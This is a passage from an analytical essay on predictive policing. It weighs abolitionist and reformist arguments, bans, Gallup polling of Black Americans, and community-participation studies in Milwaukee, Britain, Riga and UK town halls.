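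The best evidence for the coalition's criticism of surveillance oversight laws comes from its opponents. Brian Hofer, who campaigns for these laws, told the Los Angeles police that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under his model. Southerland, an abolitionist who accepts that criticism, studied how the laws work in practice for *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*. Apart from bans on particular technologies, he found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping any tool.

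Southerland would use these laws anyway, as a "ratchet" for larger changes. He wants campaigners to amend them, use the disclosures, and turn each vote into a chance to organise. The Los Angeles case partly supports him. LASER had been running for years before the coalition pieced together how it worked, and a law requiring a published policy might have given the coalition some of that information at the start. But such disclosures can lack detail. A New York watchdog complained in 2021 that the police there had refused to name the surveillance tools and suppliers they used, according to The Nation.

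### Using data against the police

Opponents of predictive policing also disagree about whether to use data and AI themselves. Some would refuse both, for the reasons in Kaba's checklist. Others would use them to monitor the police and courts. Court-watching volunteers, for example, sit in public hearings and write down what judges and prosecutors do. The Chicago classifier for complaints about the police is another example.

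One such project, the Small Town Policing Accountability Lab, began in 2021 with residents of Williamstown, Massachusetts, who wanted someone to analyse their police department's data. It later expanded to Durham, North Carolina. In *Community-driven data science practices*, Barreda, Diaz Eaton and colleagues (2026) defend such work on practical grounds, arguing that people in power often ignore what residents say about their own lives but find it harder to ignore the same thing in numbers.

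The coalition is closer to this position than its rhetoric suggests. According to WRAP, a homelessness campaign group, more than two dozen people spent 15 months on the coalition's 2021 report, *Automating Banishment*, and worked from hundreds of police documents. The coalition objects to police using data to examine themselves, asking, "Who asked police to use data-mining for accountability and fairness?" The difference lies in who holds the data and whom it describes. Counterdata has its own weakness, though, because much of it comes from police files. Outsiders can easily mistake a gap in a police database for a fact about people, as the coalition's reading of the 112 zero scores shows.

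A few abolitionists want AI for work that has nothing to do with the police. Wang, Epps and colleagues, who wrote *AI for Abolition* (2025), are designing a system for practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. Restorative justice brings together people who did harm and people who suffered it to repair the damage, and transformative justice also deals with the conditions behind the harm. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners with nearly 100 years of combined experience, and six of them then joined a group session to imagine which tools would help.

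They wanted help with agendas, emails and teaching materials, someone or something to debrief with after a hard session, and statistics for funders on how many people they had helped. None of these uses involves a chatbot talking to the people in the dispute.

The researchers drew six principles from the interviews, beginning with "Violence creates more violence", and turned them into 12 questions about a language model's answers. One is whether an answer avoids words such as "punishment". Another is whether it accounts for cases where going to the police or the courts would cause more harm. The researchers plan to put each prompt to several models ten times, and have people compare the answers in pairs and score them on a five-point scale against each value. In mid-2025 they were still gathering material for the prompts and had no results. The models they named are now old, but the same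 test would work on newer ones.

The 12 questions leave out the risk that prosecutors could use transcripts of the sessions. Practitioners want to record and transcribe sessions in which people may admit to serious harm, and the answers to a prompt can't show whether a court could obtain the recordings.

### Do bans hold?

By 2022 at least 17 American cities had banned government use of facial recognition, The Nation reported. Virginia barred local police from using it, then loosened the rule within about a year. In Alameda County, California, activists sued over claims that investigators had used free trials of a facial recognition service to get around a ban. Public protest is no more reliable than a ban. In 2021 an outcry made New York's police give up a robot dog after about six deployments, but the city brought it back in 2023.

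Bans on predictive policing are fewer. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, passed the first one in the United States in 2020. A city ban binds only the city's own police, so a driver there could still be stopped because a federal algorithm flagged their travel patterns.

The European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not ban forecasts about places, or systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Operation LASER would probably have been legal under the Act, because analysts calculated the scores by simple addition and used arrest records.

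Police can also replace a discontinued tool with others that nobody has banned. According to *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (grace, 2026) on its website, the coalition met in August 2026 to discuss widening its fight over data-driven policing to include real-time crime centres, which it calls "spy hubs" fed by licence-plate readers. The group now faces a bigger system than LASER, which ended seven years earlier.

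Rahman had expected this. He told the 2024 workshop that "predictive policing" was more of a branding term than a technology, and that police were moving towards single platforms that combine prediction with cameras and gunshot detectors. He therefore wants campaigns to oppose policing as a whole. On this view, a ban is still worth demanding, but replacement tools show that it doesn't go far enough. But the abolitionist case then depends on cutting police budgets, which is much harder to achieve than banning one product.

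### People in danger now

Someone who expects to be shot this month can't wait for better housing. The strongest objection on that person's behalf is based on focused deterrence, in which police, service providers and community members approach the few people most likely to be involved in violence with a warning and an offer of help. The researcher Thomas Abt told the 2024 workshop that there is evidence that focused deterrence works, and that it relies on some of the same data as person-based forecasting. The National Academies' account treats the two as separate approaches.

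Rahman answers that police are the wrong people to deliver help, because residents may refuse it from someone who can arrest them. Chicago's READI programme gives him some support, because the men who most clearly benefited came to it through outreach workers. But an algorithm that used police records seems to have helped those workers choose better whom to reach first, and an abolitionist who refuses all police data would have to give up that help.

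People on a flawed list need a remedy before anyone abolishes the list. Kaba, whom Southerland quotes, leaves room for this: "I don't know anybody who is an abolitionist who doesn't support some reforms." She asks whether a reform would make the system harder to dismantle later. A right to see and appeal one's own entry might pass that test, since every successful appeal would shorten the list.

An appeals process would also have helped the police. If the Los Angeles department had offered one in 2018, some of the 112 people with zero points might have got off the list months sooner, and Moore could have told the commission at the April 2019 hearing that the problem was already fixed.

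## Who speaks for affected communities

Most of the critics run re-entry groups, campaign in coalitions or work for civil-liberties charities. Even the Chicago interviews reached community members only through such groups. Most people on heavily patrolled streets belong to none of them, and the police also claim to speak for these people. One officer told Ziosi and Pruss that the residents of Black and Brown neighbourhoods were "the silent majority", adding, "They want us there, they need us."

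### The view from the margins

Ziosi and Pruss use standpoint theory to justify giving the most weight to people whom the criminal legal system has harmed. According to the theory, a history of repression and resistance makes these people better at recognising injustice, and so better able to question arrangements that others take for granted. A commuter driving through a neighbourhood might notice only a parked police car, while a young man who lives there might remember the officers who searched him last month and wrote nothing down.

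But people at the margins disagree with one another. The Chicago re-entry organisers disagreed over whether to reject such tools or help build them, and some older Black residents in a large American city asked for more police during an election. All of these people can claim a view from the margins, so a city cannot use the theory alone to decide whose advice to follow.

The community worker who described those residents attributed their request to police being "the only tool they know", and Ziosi and Pruss present it as against the residents' own interests. That may be right, but then some marginalised people understand their situation better than others, and the theory cannot explain the difference by appealing to life at the margins. Perhaps people who have spent years resisting the police understand more than neighbours who have not. In that case the theory favours activists, and cannot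 be used to prove that they speak for their neighbours.

The theory works better as a guide to who is likely to know what. A man on parole knows how a routine stop affects him, and a developer probably doesn't. But he doesn't learn from being stopped whether more patrols would prevent robberies. If they would, his neighbour who was robbed has an equal right to a say in whether to have them.

### What Black Americans tell pollsters

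Polls reach people who don't belong to any organized group. In June and July 2020, soon after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Gallup asked a large national sample whether they wanted the police to spend more time in their area, the same amount or less. Gallup asked again in October 2021. *Black Americans’ Perceptions of Criminal Justice and Personal Safety* (Brenan and McCarthy, 2022) gives the results.

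| Black adults | More time (%) | Same (%) | Less time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, June–July 2020 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Often see police in their neighbourhood, 2020 | 10 | 56 | 34 |
| Rarely or never see police there, 2020 | 25 | 67 | 8 |
| Not at all confident that police would treat them with respect, 2020 | 18 | 23 | 59 |
| All, October 2021 | 25 | 60 | 13 |

Gallup reported in 2020 that 81 per cent of Black Americans wanted at least as much police time as they already had. The same answers show that 80 per cent did not want more. The poll therefore supports the Chicago officer's claim if he meant that most Black residents want the police to stay, but contradicts it if he meant that they want more officers.

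Of the groups in the poll, people who often see police are the closest to residents of a forecast area, since forecasts tend to send officers to places that police already visit. Most people in this group wanted no change in police time, but more than three times as many wanted less as wanted more. Among people who had dealt with an officer in the past year, 21 per cent wanted less police time, only slightly more than the 18 per cent of everyone else. How the officer behaved mattered more. Of those who said the police had not treated them with courtesy or respect, 45 per cent wanted less police time, compared with 13 per cent of those who felt respected.

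These figures are limited evidence about predictive policing. They describe Black adults across the country, many of whom live nowhere near a hot spot, and Gallup's account of the 2020 survey does not break down results by income, so it does not show what poor residents want. People answered online and in English, a method likely to miss many who have just left prison. The question was also not about software, and someone who wants regular foot patrols on their street could still object to a computer choosing where officers go.

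The question included no alternative to the police either, so it cannot test the idea that police are the only tool people know. Another part of the October 2021 survey is a better test. In it, 57 per cent of Black adults strongly agreed with promoting community-based alternatives, such as programmes that step in to prevent violence, while 25 per cent strongly agreed with moving money from police budgets to social programmes and 13 per cent with abolishing police departments. Total support was probably higher, because these figures leave out people who agreed less strongly. Many Black adults evidently know of other tools and want them, but far fewer are keen to take the money from the police.

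This is awkward for abolitionists who speak on behalf of Black communities. But it doesn't support leaving policing as it is, since 88 per cent of Black adults said that policing needed major changes, and 63 per cent strongly agreed with ending stop-and-frisk, in which police stop people without good grounds. A person can consistently want the same number of officers and an end to random searches.

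Fear may explain the older residents' request better than ignorance does. In June 2021, 57 per cent of Black adults aged 65 and over felt safe walking alone at night where they lived, the lowest figure for any age group, Black or white. In a later Gallup poll, reported in *How do Black Americans feel about police?* (Rascius, 2025), older Black adults also viewed the police more favourably than younger ones did. Gallup thought this age gap might come from different life experiences.

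Black women have reason to worry about both crime and the police. In 2021, 59 per cent of them felt safe at night, compared with 76 per cent of Black men, and a separate Gallup analysis found that they had less confidence in their local police. In 2025, 77 per cent of Black adults still told Gallup that the police treated Black people less fairly than white people.

### Sixty people and a crime map

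For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) built a crime map with adjustable settings and gave it to 60 people in Milwaukee between May and August 2019. This let the researchers study how people reason about a forecasting tool after using one, which a poll cannot show. The participants were 39 residents with no relevant background, 14 people who worked with software or data, and 7 police officers.

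The map used a common method called kernel density estimation. The software turns each recorded crime into a small hill, highest where the crime happened, and adds the hills together, so that several crimes close together form a hot spot. The main setting, the bandwidth, controls how wide each hill is. If two robberies took place a few streets apart, narrow hills will leave two separate peaks, while wide ones will merge them into one larger hot spot. Users could also change the shape of the hills and how the software measured distance. The data covered robbery, theft and car theft from 2012 to 2017.

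The researchers asked people to count the hot spots on three maps, each harder to read than the last. Participants then placed five circles, each showing the area one patrol unit could cover. Most residents spread the circles out so that most neighbourhoods would see some police. The officers put them close together so that a colleague in trouble could get help quickly.

None of the officers changed the settings, even when the researchers urged them to, while residents and technical experts made new maps to see what would happen. Several residents realised that the hot spots were estimates that moved when the settings changed. Haque and colleagues attributed the officers' behaviour to anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. They also found that officers overestimated the number of hot spots, but they compared the officers' estimates with the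 number the software identified. An officer who knows that robbers favour a particular junction could disagree with the software and be right. The officers also wanted features the map lacked, such as police district boundaries, which may be why they did little with it. Seven officers are too few to show how police in general use such maps.

Many residents asked what the tool was for. One suspected that it would send police "where they can make the most money", and gave speed traps as an example. Another thought that officers should look for violence and harassment rather than theft, one of the three crimes on the map. Others liked the map as public information and would use it to choose a house or a school district. One person suggested checking it before paying for a garage space. These uses don't require police patrols, but they would help people who can afford to move more than they would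 help neighbours who cannot.

Technical experts also worried about the tool, and one raised the feedback loop, using police tickets as the example. One of the police officers pointed out that some callers report a Black person as suspicious but cannot say why, and that the department must still send someone. The officer called this "walking while black". Someone inside the police could see this injustice clearly. Such calls weaken the case for forecasts that rely on emergency calls in general, but they do less to weaken the case for forecasts that use only reports of burglary or car theft.

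The study is weaker evidence about the people police stop most. The researchers counted anyone without relevant expertise as a "community member", including people who might never have had any trouble with the law. Of the 60 participants, 49 were aged 30 or under, and 21 were full-time students. The researchers asked about race, but their published table of participants leaves it out, so readers cannot tell whether Milwaukee's most heavily policed residents saw the map differently from everyone else.

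### Thirty people in Britain

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop for people chosen because they knew about racial bias in British policing: 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. In mixed groups, participants considered 13 uses of AI, with an information sheet on each. A group could mark a use green (low risk), amber (medium risk, for specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (unacceptable, do not deploy).

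All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping marked it amber. Participants thought planning where to send officers was legitimate, but objected to using arrest data and to treating more arrests as a success. They also feared a "whack-a-mole" approach that ignored the causes of crime. All four groups that rated the prediction of reoffending marked it red. They rejected the idea itself, partly because they could not see how a score would stop anyone from offending. They suggested asking what would help the person, such as housing or work, much as Barabas and colleagues had proposed for American courts and prisons.

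People whose work concerns racial bias rated forecasts of people much more harshly than forecasts of places. This difference matters because critics often attack "predictive policing" as a whole. Those who gave the ratings were also less hostile to AI than officers in an earlier Scottish study, who disliked both risk scores and facial recognition.

Jorgensen and colleagues say that the participants rejected three uses outright, but this overstates the opposition to two of them. Three of the five groups that rated predicting who would become a victim of crime chose amber, as did two of the five that rated AI advice about whether to continue an investigation.

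The ratings are also hard to attribute to the community representatives. Each group included officers and chose one colour together, so nobody can know whether the representatives would have marked hot-spot mapping amber on their own. At first, some representatives needed encouragement to speak because they felt they knew too little about AI. Many of the officers knew no more but seemed not to need encouragement. The researchers mixed the groups again in the afternoon and helped quieter people join in, and they thought everyone was confident by the end of the day. They did not record the discussions, which may have made people more candid, but it means outsiders can see only the worksheets.

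Most participants came through networks connected with the Police Race Action Plan, a British police programme to reduce racial disparities. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that the workshop therefore left out people who think working with the police is the wrong strategy, including some from the communities that policing harms most. They add that different participants might have given different ratings. They say a police force or company would be misusing the study if it cited the results as support for a technology or as proof that it had consulted communities. They also say the ratings should not be applied to other countries, because a mistaken forecast is more dangerous where police are routinely armed.

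People who refuse to attend workshops hold roughly the position of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, whose members go to official meetings to protest rather than to advise. Workshop conclusions therefore tend to be more favorable to predictive policing tools than the opinions of people who did not attend. Campaign groups have the opposite bias, because someone who thinks a crime map is useful has little reason to join a campaign against it.

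### Taking part in the design

Some critics want residents to help make the tools. A Chicago re-entry organiser wanted residents to be "an active creator of the system" and was dismissive of consultation in which researchers "sit down with a group of folks" and then build the tool by themselves. A re-entry worker doubted that having Black or Brown developers would be enough and wanted those developers to have "training and knowledge around systems of bias" as well.

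A project in Riga, Latvia, is a more modest version. *Building A Civic Tool for Community-Police Engagement to Adapt Neighborhood Policing* (Annapureddy, Droz and colleagues, 2026) describes two years of work with the municipal police, city staff and local organisations on a tool that sets the results of a street survey beside the police's own incident records. Patrol officers ask people how safe they feel, a city official asks how well neighbours get on, and staff from independent organisations ask whether people trust the police, so nobody has to tell an officer that they distrust the police. The police can use the answers to move patrols or call a public meeting.

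This corrects a weakness of forecasts based on crime records, which contain nothing about people's fears or their trust in the police. But the police still decide what to do with the answers, and Annapureddy and colleagues, one of whom works for the Riga force, found that a hierarchical institution limits how far others can take part. Four independent organisations that worked on the environment and the rights of pedestrians and cyclists attended an early design workshop. None was a group for people with criminal records. The pilot seems to have increased contact between officers and residents, which the researchers count as a gain, but abolitionists such as Mariame Kaba want less contact with the police.

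A police force that has held workshops could also call its software "community-designed", much as others have called theirs "evidence-based", and local critics would find that label hard to dispute if some of their neighbours had helped. Whether the label is deserved depends mostly on whether residents could have stopped the project. In the British workshop they could mark a use red, but no police force had to comply. The Chicago organiser's proposal goes further than consultation, but a resident who helps create a system without being able to cancel it gains influence over its details and loses some freedom to oppose it.

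A right to cancel would raise the question of who should hold it. If a re-entry group held it, residents who want the tool would have no say. If every resident had a vote, neighbours who risk much less in a police stop would probably outnumber people on parole. Residents could elect a panel with seats reserved for people who have been in prison, but someone would still have to decide how many seats to reserve.

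Taking part in research can also be a burden. The participant who complained to Ziosi and Pruss about researchers who never come back works with people returning to Chicago from prison. Asked for the names of others to interview, this person said, "Our community is exploited, often by academia," and declined to put anyone else in that position.

The refusal also affected the evidence, because Ziosi and Pruss relied on referrals and so lost contact with the people they most needed to hear from, according to standpoint theory. They accept that they received more from their unpaid participants than they could give back. They planned to share their work with the participants and credit those who wished it. They would like researchers to build relationships with communities before a project begins and give them more ownership of it.

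Paying people is the easier improvement, and it would at least stop salaried academics from collecting free advice from people who may be struggling to find work. Giving a community group ownership of the research would go further, because the group could help choose the questions. But the group might also be tempted to leave out an unwelcome answer, such as the older residents' request for more police.

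### The town halls of autumn 2026

Campaigners can also call their own meetings. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* announced three town halls on police AI and crime prediction, in London on 17 September, Manchester on 24 September and Bristol on 1 October. The coalition of the same name, which hosted them, brings together digital rights, racial justice and migrant groups. In January, the Home Office had said it would invest £115 million in spreading AI across the 43 police forces of England and Wales.

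The meetings avoided several faults of the research studies. No police officer helped choose the guests, and the London event was in the evening, with food, which makes it easier for people with jobs to attend. In the London invitation, Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, the organisers complained that police ignore the views of racialised and marginalised communities. The speakers listed in Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Manchester Townhall* included Kids of Colour, the Northern Police Monitoring Project and a member of Open Rights Group's staff.

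However, the coalition already wanted to end predictive policing when it invited people to discuss the harms of the tools and what communities and councils could do instead. That is a normal way to organise a campaign, but a full hall would show only that the campaign has support. The invitations don't show what the people who came thought.

The coalition also objects that police are introducing these tools without the public's "meaningful engagement and consent". This objection is hard to reconcile with its call for an end to the tools, because people asked for consent may give it. The British workshop suggests that some people would accept hot-spot mapping if police stopped relying on arrest data and did not treat arrests as the goal, and a ban would take that choice away from them.
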